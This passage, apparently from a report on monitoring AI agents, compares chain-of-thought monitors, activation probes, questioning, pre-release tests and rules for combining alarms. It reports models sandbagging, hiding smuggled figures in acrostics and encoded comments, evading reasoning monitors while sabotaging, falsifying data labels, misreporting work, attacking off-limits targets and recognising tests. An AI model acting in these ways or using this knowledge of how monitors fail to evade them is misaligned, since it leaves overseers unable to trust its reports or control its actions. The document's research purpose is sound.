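A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. A monitor can search it for signs of intent that the model's actions do not reveal. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its answers alone cannot show whether it lacked the ability or was *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming), but its reasoning may. Reading a chain of thought takes about as much effort as reading other text of the same length, but the developer may not share it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

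This indicator misses violations when the text omits or disguises the real reason for an action. It raises false alarms when a model considers an improper action and then drops it. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, the monitor wrongly flagged reasoning in which Sol had tried a shortcut and later removed it.

Different monitors can also produce very different results from the same reasoning. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics with misleading cues, such as a claim that a professor favoured answer A. They counted switching to the suggested answer as misbehaviour. Among the monitors they compared, GPT-4o-mini was the most oversensitive and GPT-5-nano the least sensitive.

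They used the disagreement to train a third model, Qwen3-4B. From 22,448 reports by the two monitors, they selected 7,352 pairs in which one report was right and the other wrong about the same reasoning, and trained the model to prefer the correct report. By their count, it scored highest on six of the eight kinds of cue.

The gain looks smaller when the trained model is compared with the same model before training. Averaged over the four sets of questions, training raised its score on only four of the eight kinds of cue. On cues that offered unauthorised information, the kind closest to breaking a limit of authority, the score fell from about 83 to 69 out of 100. The scores combine how often the monitor flagged anything with how often the models switched or kept their answers, so they are not ordinary miss and false-alarm rates and show only approximately whether the monitor flagged the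 right cases.

#### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines *monitorability* as how well a monitor can infer a fact about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It distinguishes this from *faithfulness*, which is how completely the text reflects the computation behind an answer. For example, a model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text would then be incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact could still follow the calculation.

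The evaluations contain three types of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to determine something that researchers can verify independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

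The score, *g-mean²*, is the product of sensitivity and specificity. A monitor that flags a random share *q* of cases scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1. The score does not depend on the base rate. The monitor in the earlier million-session example had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it would score 0.89, even though fewer than 1% of its alarms were real. A high g-mean² shows that the reasoning is informative, but not that reviewers could handle the alarms.

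Intervention tests must first check that the hint affects the model's answers, because it may have no effect. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and compare how often the model gives the suggested answer. Chance alone will make about half of all useless hints appear to have some effect. The researchers therefore use 60% of the runs to check that the effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, and calculate the score only from the other 40%. Using the same runs for both would favour problems on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

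This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings, that monitorability on a sandbagging test fell during one training run. With the new method, too few problems after about step 600 showed a real effect to support any score. The model had largely stopped responding to the incentive to sandbag, so there was little sandbagging to detect.

#### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests used Sol as the monitor and gave it the chain of thought, the actions, or both. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor had only the chain of thought, and generally lower when it had both. Much of the difference came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning of equal length, but in others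 it remained. In one health test, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor had access only to the models' actions. In some tests, the higher score reflected greater openness, because Astra's final answers cited the hint more often. In another test, OpenAI had both models smuggle confidential figures out in a document, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully. It usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them in acrostics and image data.

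OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning text on request, such as by avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly.

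OpenAI also told models to sabotage its software and conceal the sabotage, because hiding a plan is different from following a formatting request. Astra evaded monitors that read only the chain of thought much more often than Sol did. Monitors that saw Astra's actions did considerably better, and a specialised monitor that read the full record caught almost everything. OpenAI built that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

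These results are for a model instructed to hide. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so complex misconduct should still leave traces. That protection is weakening, though, because Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

### Activation probes

While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, or *activations*, for each token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe requires little extra computation, and it can classify a request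 before the model starts to respond. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use one.

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in the text sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro used as classifiers, and more accurate than the smaller Flash Lite, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers passed the 8% of cases with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in the public version of Gemini. The error figures come from test datasets, so they do not measure how many attacks the deployed probes miss.

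Long inputs were the main difficulty. Many probes average their scores over all tokens, so 50 tokens describing an attack make up half of the average in a 100-token message but only 0.05% in a 100,000-token document. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest scores instead. Training directly on long inputs could achieve similar accuracy but cost more than ten times as much. Conversations over several turns and disguised requests remained difficult, and none of the designs greatly reduced the success of attackers who kept adapting.

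These probes look for misuse by users, so they are weak evidence about whether probes can find an agent's own violations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) begins to address that problem by training probes to detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. Some of these probes read only the last token of the text, while another combines activations from many tokens and layers of the model. Such probes could become much more important if models continue to write shorter reasoning.

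A simpler signal can be as good as a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In every tested model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as a probe did, or better. The probe's advantage was that it could flag a hallucination before the model started to answer. The paper recommends combining the two but did not test the combination.

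### Questions put to the model

An operator can ask an agent whether it exceeded its instructions. This takes a few hundred tokens and a few seconds, and the answer may explain an action that a log only records. But the answer's accuracy depends on the agent's honesty.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. The lower rate is better, but it does not make Astra's denials reliable in the few runs where it has falsified data.

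Models also make false statements about their work when no one has questioned them. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misleading reports, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task required a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

Questions can produce false alarms too. In roughly 20% to 27% of cases in the November 2025 study, the reasoning models switched to a wrong answer that the prompt had suggested. A question such as "Why did you delete the file?" also suggests that the agent deleted it, so the agent may admit to something it never did. It is safer to ask an open question about what happened and then compare the answer with a log.

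### Reports from users and outsiders

Users sometimes notice violations that automated monitors miss, because they know what they wanted. Outsiders may notice an agent on their systems when its operator has no record of its access. These reports are easy to collect but take time to investigate, and they can arrive weeks after the event.

User reports are nearly useless for estimating how often violations happen. Some users never check the work, and others report a refusal or an ordinary mistake as misconduct. Someone whose duplicate notifications had stopped would have had no obvious reason to suspect that Astra had read Slack messages with a secret token. However, reports are a good source of hard test cases. OpenAI uses conversations in which users flagged factual errors to compare new models with old ones, and it warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal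 use.

### Tests before release

A pre-release test puts a model in a situation where it could break a rule and records what it does. The test takes staff time and computing power, but it is the only one of these indicators that can reveal a problem before any customer encounters it. The testers design the situation, so they often know the right verdict in advance. Its main weakness is that a result from one situation may not hold in another.

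Two tests of Astra show how large this gap can be. OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises, but in simulations where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Someone who saw only the first test would conclude that Astra respects the limits of such an exercise, but the second suggests that this depends heavily on how clearly the instructions state them.

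OpenAI also tried to make its tests resemble real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had each model redo the final turn with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's results and 73 of Sol's. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on the models' chain of thought, which is less informative in Astra. If it had caught 90% of Sol's serious violations and only 42% of Astra's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. Astra's actions are clearer, which makes such a large gap in detection less likely, but the flags alone cannot rule it out.

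A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo found signs of this recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Evidence read | Main blind spot | Can the monitored model influence it? |
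|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule check | Actions and their order | Anything no rule describes | Only by choosing actions that fit the rules, unless it also supplies the event labels |
| Network and system logs | Connections, commands, file access | Purpose and permission | No, if a separate system keeps them; yes, if it can edit them |
| Input or output classifier | One request, answer or command | Context from the rest of the task | Outputs yes, through wording; user requests no |
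| Transcript monitor | Messages, actions and results | Subtle violations with an innocent explanation | Yes, through how it describes its actions |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Reasoning text | Reasons that the model leaves out | Yes, and Astra can do so much more than earlier models |
| Activation probe | Internal numerical states | Cases unlike its training examples | Less directly than text, but nobody has shown that it cannot |
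| Questions to the model | The model's own answers | Whatever it denies or does not know | Yes, almost completely |
| Reports from users and outsiders | Visible results and effects | Violations that nobody notices | Partly, through its final report |
| Tests before release | Behaviour in staged situations | Situations that the testers did not stage | Yes, if it recognises the test |

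## Rules for combining indicators

An operator who runs several monitors needs a rule for combining their results into one decision. The rule can matter more than the quality of any single monitor. Three monitors may catch nearly every violation but raise tens of thousands of false alarms under one rule, while under another the same three may catch about half the violations and raise fewer than ten false alarms.

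### Any, all or most

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic rules doctors use to combine test results. Under the "any" rule, one positive test is enough for a positive diagnosis. The "all" rule requires every test to be positive, and the majority rule requires more than half.

Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of compliant sessions, and their errors are independent, so one monitor's mistake on a session doesn't make another's more likely. Shared errors can change the results greatly. The formulas below give the chance of a combined alarm when each monitor flags a session with probability *p*. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the combined sensitivity, and 0.02 gives the combined false-alarm rate. The last two columns apply the results to a million sessions with 100 violations.

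| Rule | Chance of an alarm | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | *p* | 80% | 2% | 80 | 19,998 |
| Any | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ | 99.2% | 5.9% | 99 | 58,802 |
| Majority | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ | 89.6% | 0.12% | 90 | 1,184 |
| All | *p*³ | 51.2% | 0.0008% | 51 | 8 |

The majority rule beats a single monitor on both counts, because two monitors have to make the same mistake before the combination does.

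*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for two tests that hold even when their errors are not independent. Under the "any" rule, the false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two tests' rates, which is 4% for two of these monitors. Under the "all" rule, the sensitivity is at least the sum of the two sensitivities minus one, or 60%. An operator can therefore add the false-alarm rates to get a safe upper estimate of the reviewers' workload.

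The "any" rule can also add false alarms without catching more cases. Fanshawe and colleagues studied 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers, and the second also missed the tenth. Counting a positive result on either test therefore caught no more cancers, but it raised false positives from 129 to 177. The study included only ten patients with cancer, so it can't rule out a gain in a larger group.

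### Repeated checks

An operator can apply the "any" rule without intending to. If a monitor checks an agent after every step and interrupts it whenever a score is too high, a single false alarm is enough to stop a compliant session. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the false-alarm rate per session is 22.6% after five checks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty.

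The operator should set an acceptable false-alarm rate for a whole session and calculate the rate for each check from it. If each session has 20 independent checks, keeping false alarms to 1% of sessions requires a false-alarm rate of only about 0.05% per check. Alternatively, the operator can record the highest score in each of many compliant sessions and set the threshold from those scores.

Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data, for the same reason that it takes a lot of data to show that violations are rare. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent compliant cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000. Even then, the guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

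A monitor can also rank cases well and still be useless at the required threshold. Gao tested activation probes on an agent that read planted instructions and sometimes obeyed them. One probe scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one about 92% of the time. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases, each with ten attempts at the same task, and set a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds intended to give 10%. An operator who looked only at the ranking would have missed both problems. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the test too small for a firm conclusion.

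### Weighing the evidence

Counting flags treats every monitor as equally informative. A *likelihood ratio* measures how informative a result is by dividing its probability in a violating session by its probability in a compliant one. For the monitors above, a flag has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.2.

If errors are independent, the operator can multiply these ratios by the odds of a violation before any monitoring. Adding logarithms is equivalent and gives the weighted sum

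log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + log(ratio 3).

If one session in 10,000 is a violation, a session that only one monitor flags has about a one in 6,000 chance of being a violation. Two flags raise the chance to about one in 32, and three raise it to 86%. The second and third flags matter far more than the first because false alarms are much more common than violations.

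Since these three monitors are equally good, the sum depends only on how many of them flag the session. Different alarm thresholds on the sum reproduce the "any", majority and "all" rules. The weights matter when monitors differ. Suppose a log check has 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, while two classifiers each have 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. A flag from the log check alone multiplies the odds by about 40. Flags from only the two classifiers multiply the odds by about 13. The majority rule would raise an alarm only in the second case, although the first is stronger evidence.

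By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no rule detects more violations at a given false-alarm rate than a threshold on the correct likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio can also use a monitor's full score, so a nearly certain classifier counts for more than one just over its threshold.

But the operator has to estimate the ratios from cases with known answers, which are scarce. Fanshawe and colleagues list logistic regression, which learns one weight per test from such cases, among the usual methods. Its ordinary form needs the result of every test on every case, so a programme that runs its expensive monitors only on suspicious sessions won't have the data to use it.

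### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses few resources screens everything, and a more resource-intensive one examines only what the first flags. OpenAI uses this arrangement for some of its monitoring. Both stages must flag a violation to raise an alarm, so the cascade's sensitivity is the first stage's sensitivity multiplied by the second's sensitivity on the violations that reach it. Under independence, two of the example monitors in sequence catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of violations and raise false alarms on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of compliant sessions.

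Running both monitors on every session under the "all" rule would be exactly as accurate as the cascade, but the second monitor would have to read a million sessions instead of about 20,000.

The second monitor cannot catch violations that the first one misses. Here the first monitor misses 20 of the 100 violations, so even a perfect second stage could catch only the other 80. The usual remedy is to make the first stage very sensitive and accept many false alarms. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes this arrangement in HIV testing, where a highly specific second test confirms the first. If the first monitor had 99% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate, and the second had 90% and 0.1%, the cascade would catch 89% of violations with false alarms on 0.02% of compliant sessions, but the second monitor would have to read about 200,000 sessions.

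The stage that uses less compute can also be the more accurate one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human review. They were also about 3,300 times faster.

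Reviewers can sample the sessions that the first stage passed, but this finds few of the violations it missed. In the first cascade above, about one passed session in 49,000 contains a violation, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of including one. Sampling is more useful for estimating how many violations the first stage misses, though that also takes a very large sample when violations are this rare. An operator can also send cases to the next stage when the first monitor is uncertain about them, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with their probes.

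### The athlete biological passport

Anti-doping authorities have combined several of these rules since 2009 in the *athlete biological passport*, an electronic record of an athlete's test results over several years. The International Testing Agency's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists a blood module for detecting blood manipulation, a steroid module and an endocrine module for growth hormone.

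The blood module was a response to doping with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells and so carry more oxygen. Athletes can inject a synthetic version. *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* gives the detection window of an improved direct test as 24 to 85 hours, so an athlete can easily test negative a week after an injection. Before direct tests existed, authorities set the same upper limits on red-cell measures for everybody. An athlete with naturally low values could raise them considerably by doping without exceeding those limits.

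#### Markers and an individual baseline

The passport tracks the effects of doping, which last longer than the drug. Two important markers are haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, and the percentage of reticulocytes, which are newly made red cells. When an athlete stops taking EPO, haemoglobin stays high for a while but the body slows its production of new cells. A third marker, the OFF-score, combines the two to detect this pattern:

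OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage).

A statistical model then predicts the range in which the athlete's next result should fall if nothing unusual has happened. At first the range comes from the general population, adjusted for characteristics such as sex, age, sport and altitude. After each sample, the model uses Bayes' rule to move the range towards the athlete's own values, and the range gradually narrows.

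A simplified version for one marker shows how this works. Let the population average be *M*, with a standard deviation of *B* between athletes and *W* between samples from the same athlete. After *n* samples with an average of *A*, the best estimate of the athlete's true level is

(*M*/*B*² + *nA*/*W*²) ÷ (1/*B*² + *n*/*W*²).

The variance of that estimate is 1 ÷ (1/*B*² + *n*/*W*²), and adding *W*² gives the variance of the next sample. Suppose *M* is 150 grams of haemoglobin per litre, *B* is 10 and *W* is 5. Before the first sample, the range expected to contain 99% of results is about 121 to 179. After ten samples averaging 140, it is about 127 to 154. A result of 160 would then be outside this athlete's range, even though it is ordinary for the population.

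#### From one flag to three experts

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)* uses different rules at different stages. If any primary marker falls outside the 99% range, an expert has to review the athlete's biological passport. This "any" rule necessarily flags some clean athletes. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* reports that authorities collect more than 30,000 blood samples a year. Even if nobody doped and the model were perfectly calibrated, a single marker would produce about 300 flags a year. An athlete with 43 clean samples would have about a 35% chance of at least one flag on that marker.

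A flag at the 99% level therefore doesn't mean that the athlete has probably doped. The expert, who doesn't know the athlete's identity, judges how likely the passport data would be if the athlete had doped and how likely they would be given normal physiology or illness, then compares the two as an informal likelihood ratio. If the expert's opinion is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without knowing the first opinion. The case can proceed only if all three agree. The athlete can then explain the results, and the experts review the explanation.

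WADA also reduces the main weakness of a cascade by letting experts review passports that the model has not flagged, for example after a tip about an athlete. For these passports, the experts need stronger evidence to conclude that doping is likely.

The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *World Athletics v Kibet Koech* (2026) shows the process in a real case. Benard Kibet Koech, a Kenyan runner who finished fifth in the 10,000 metres at the Paris Olympics, had 23 valid samples in his passport. The decisive samples were from the weeks before the Games.

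| Date in 2024 | Haemoglobin (g/dl) | Reticulocytes | OFF-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 15.4 | 1.92% | 70.9 |
| 26 June | 16.5 | 1.69% | 87.0 |
| 4 July | 17.2 | 1.03% | 111.1 |
| 9 July | 16.2 | 0.91% | 104.8 |
| 23 July | 15.0 | 1.67% | 72.5 |

Koech's haemoglobin results of 26 June and 4 July were above his own limits, although values above 16 are not unusual in men. The OFF-score of 4 July was an outlier even at the 99.99% level. Urine tests for EPO-type drugs on 10 and 26 June were negative, which the experts considered compatible with injections between those dates.

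The order of the results mattered more than any single value. Koech's haemoglobin had also exceeded his limit in February 2023, at 16.7, but one expert testified that an isolated spike without a fall in reticulocytes could not support a finding of doping. In 2024, his high haemoglobin was followed by low reticulocytes, which fitted either the end of a course of EPO or a transfusion. Koech denied doping and blamed a combination of Covid-19, iron tablets and altitude. The tribunal rejected this, partly because his haemoglobin had risen before the reported illness, and banned him for four years.

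#### What the passport misses

An individual baseline also makes innocent changes more visible. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* examines a disputed case in which two of an athlete's 43 haemoglobin results were outside his own limits, although none was near the population limits. One of these two results followed a legal blood donation. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* reviews such influences but still describes the individual limits as rather robust.

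The method is weakest against small, steady changes. In *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, the passport identified 91.3% of the volunteers who received EPO. One volunteer it missed had blood values that varied much like those of a volunteer on a placebo. The researchers expected lower sensitivity in practice, where athletes may take smaller doses and testers, unlike the researchers, do not know when each dose is due. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* cites an experiment in which all ten volunteers on very small doses went undetected. If an athlete is already doping when the first samples are taken, the model may learn the doped values as normal.

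*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 rule violations since the passport began. Working out how many dopers the passport misses would also require a separate estimate of how many athletes dope, such as one from a survey. The passport also helps authorities decide whom to test directly, and the count may not include violations found by those tests.

An AI agent can have a baseline too. A new outside connection is more suspicious if the agent has summarised internal documents for months than if it searches the web all day. But developers change models much faster than an athlete's body changes, and a new version may need a new baseline.

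### New evidence or more alarms?

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, preprint, August 2026) tested this approach on language-model agents. The monitors learned the pattern of text, uncertainty and actions in normal runs, then measured how far each step departed from it. A monitor calibrated on one model and applied to another performed at about chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one about 88% of the time.

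These behavioural monitors were good at detecting agents that got stuck in loops or drifted from their goal. They often missed corrupted content, such as an irrelevant document or malformed data from a tool, because the agent might carry on as usual. Dubey therefore added checks on the content, such as whether a search result was relevant to the query. The comparison below covers 313 runs with corrupted content and 561 with behavioural failures. Dubey deliberately introduced all of these failures.

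| How the content checks joined the monitors | Corrupted content detected | Behavioural failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Content checks could raise additional alarms | 27% → 58% | 74% → 79% |
| All checks shared a fixed alarm budget | 27% → 45% | 74% → 73% |
| Logistic regression learned the weights | 21% → 32% | 71% → 69% |

The first row mixes two effects, because the content checks supplied new evidence and also gave the system more chances to raise an alarm. With the budget fixed, the gain on corrupted content fell from 31 percentage points to 18, and the gain on behavioural failures disappeared. The 18 points are good evidence that the new checks contained information the old monitors lacked. The other 13 points may still be worth having, but Dubey's comparison does not give the false-alarm rates needed to judge that.

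The same split applies to the three-monitor example. Going from one monitor to the "any" rule raised sensitivity from 80% to 99.2%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5.9%. Suppose each monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for violations and compliant sessions. Loosening a single monitor's threshold until its false-alarm rate reached 5.9% would raise its sensitivity to about 91%. Keeping all three monitors and tightening their thresholds until the "any" rule gave only 2% false alarms would catch about 96% of violations. Under these assumptions, most of the improvement comes from the new evidence. If the second and third monitors had been copies of the first, sensitivity at a 2% false-alarm rate would have stayed at 80%.

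The poor result for learned weights doesn't contradict the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the lemma assumes that the weights are correct. In Dubey's data, the best weights depended on how long runs continued after something went wrong. In a related test on eight datasets, a learned combination of two behavioural monitors ranked runs better on average than either monitor alone, but on seven of the datasets it did no better than whichever monitor was stronger there. Learned weights are therefore useful mainly when an operator doesn't know which monitor will suit a deployment, because they reduce the risk of relying on the weaker one.

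Dubey also found a language-model judge and a behavioural monitor with nearly opposite strengths. The judge detected every case of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted context, while the monitor detected all the corrupted context. If the judge had to confirm the monitor's alarms, as in a cascade, it would reject most of the corrupted-context alarms. When monitors are good at detecting different violations, the "any" rule is usually better, with a strict threshold for each monitor.

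The "any" rule produces far fewer false alarms when the indicators are exact checks. Dubey used one program to recalculate an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, and another check to confirm that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The behavioural monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures from the same set, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93%, with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. They work only for tasks whose result a program can recalculate.

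These results come from one author's tests, mostly on small models, and the failures were mistakes and faults rather than broken rules. The detection rates may not apply to non-compliance, but combinations still need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

### Matching the rule to the job

An alarm is worthwhile when the chance of a violation multiplied by the harm of missing it exceeds the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the harm it does. For the three example monitors and one violation in 10,000 sessions, the "any" rule is best if a miss is more than about 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the majority rule if it is between about 31 and 6,000 times as bad, and the "all" rule if it is less than about 31 times as bad. If one session in 100 contained a violation, the "any" rule would be best once a miss was about 60 times as bad. A rule that suits a risky new deployment may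 therefore raise too many false alarms in one where violations are rare, even if the monitors are the same.

Few operators can quantify the harm of a missed violation. Gao instead proposes limiting false alarms to the number reviewers can handle and choosing the rule that detects the most violations within that limit. This is easier to apply, but the number of missed violations then depends on how many reviewers there are. If the rule misses too many, the operator needs better monitors or more reviewers.

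When the aim is to catch a violation in time, the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Pausing an agent for a second automated check does little harm, so a single flag can justify it. Wrongly closing a customer's account or accusing an employee does far more harm, so these responses should require several sources to agree, much as WADA requires three experts to agree before it accuses an athlete.

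The "all" rule can be good for estimating how often violations happen, even though it misses nearly half of them. In the million sessions, it raises about 59 alarms if there are 100 violations and about eight if there are none. Under the "any" rule, chance variation in the false alarms would hide this difference. But the "all" rule's advantage depends on the monitors being almost perfectly independent. If all three shared a false alarm on one compliant session in 10,000, this would add about 100 false alarms and nearly triple the estimate.

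The "any" rule is better for supporting a claim that violations are rare, because a less sensitive rule needs a larger random sample. But in a sample of 30,000 compliant sessions, the "any" rule would flag about 1,800 by mistake, and reviewers would have to examine each of those closely before they could say the sample contained no violations.

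## When indicators fail together

The calculations for three monitors assumed that their errors were independent. Real monitors often err on the same sessions because they process the same text, were trained on similar examples, or because some cases are hard for all of them. Two indicators show *conditional dependence* if, among cases with the same true status, they tend to err on the same ones.

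Two good monitors agree on most sessions even if their errors are unrelated, because both flag most violations and pass most compliant sessions. To find out whether their errors coincide, an operator therefore has to compare their verdicts on violations and on compliant sessions separately.

### The chance that both miss

Take a violation at random. Let *X*₁ be 1 if the first indicator misses it and 0 if it catches it, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second. The product *X*₁*X*₂ is 1 only when both miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

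chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates. If *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, the covariance is

*ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Suppose each of two indicators misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, 1% of violations go undetected by both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, to 5.5%. The second indicator then misses 55% of the violations that the first missed, instead of 10%. Adding the second indicator still removes nearly half of the misses, but an operator who assumed independence would have expected it to remove nine-tenths.

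The covariance can also be negative. If the two indicators never miss the same violation, the correlation is about −0.11.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of compliant sessions and their errors are independent, both would flag about 100 sessions in a million. At a correlation of 0.5, both would flag about 5,050. An operator who requires both monitors to agree before raising an alarm would then get about 50 times as many false alarms as independence would predict. Under the "any" rule, shared false alarms reduce the total from about 19,900 to 14,950, but shared misses let more violations through.

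Agreement between monitors is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If two of the earlier example monitors, each with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, flag the same session, the odds of a violation rise by a factor of 1,600 when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 among both misses and false alarms, the odds rise by a factor of only about 71. If one session in 10,000 is a violation, the chance that a doubly flagged session is real is 14% with independent errors but only 0.7% with correlated ones. In the VOICE trial, self-reports and pill counts similarly agreed with each other but were misleading.

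### A floor under the miss rate

Some violations may leave no trace in any indicator. For example, an agent might act through an account that nobody logs, while the rule check, the transcript monitor and the classifier all depend on the log. The gap in the log is a *common cause*, a single fact, input or weakness that makes several indicators fail at once.

Suppose 3% of violations leave no trace. Each indicator still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 7.2% of the other violations. If the indicators err independently on those, the share of violations that *k* indicators all miss is

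3% + 97% × (0.072)ᵏ.

| Number of indicators | Missed by all, fully independent | Missed by all, with 3% leaving no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.003% |

The last term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, but the 3% stays the same. Even perfect indicators would miss that 3% if they all relied on the missing record. In this example, the second indicator is well worth adding, but the third adds less than half a percentage point and the fourth is almost useless.

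The correlation between two indicators would not reveal this. Here it is about 0.28, which looks modest, but another pair could have the same correlation for reasons that a third indicator would largely overcome. An operator has to know why the existing indicators fail together to know whether adding more will help.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the success of duplicate hardware does not automatically carry over to software.

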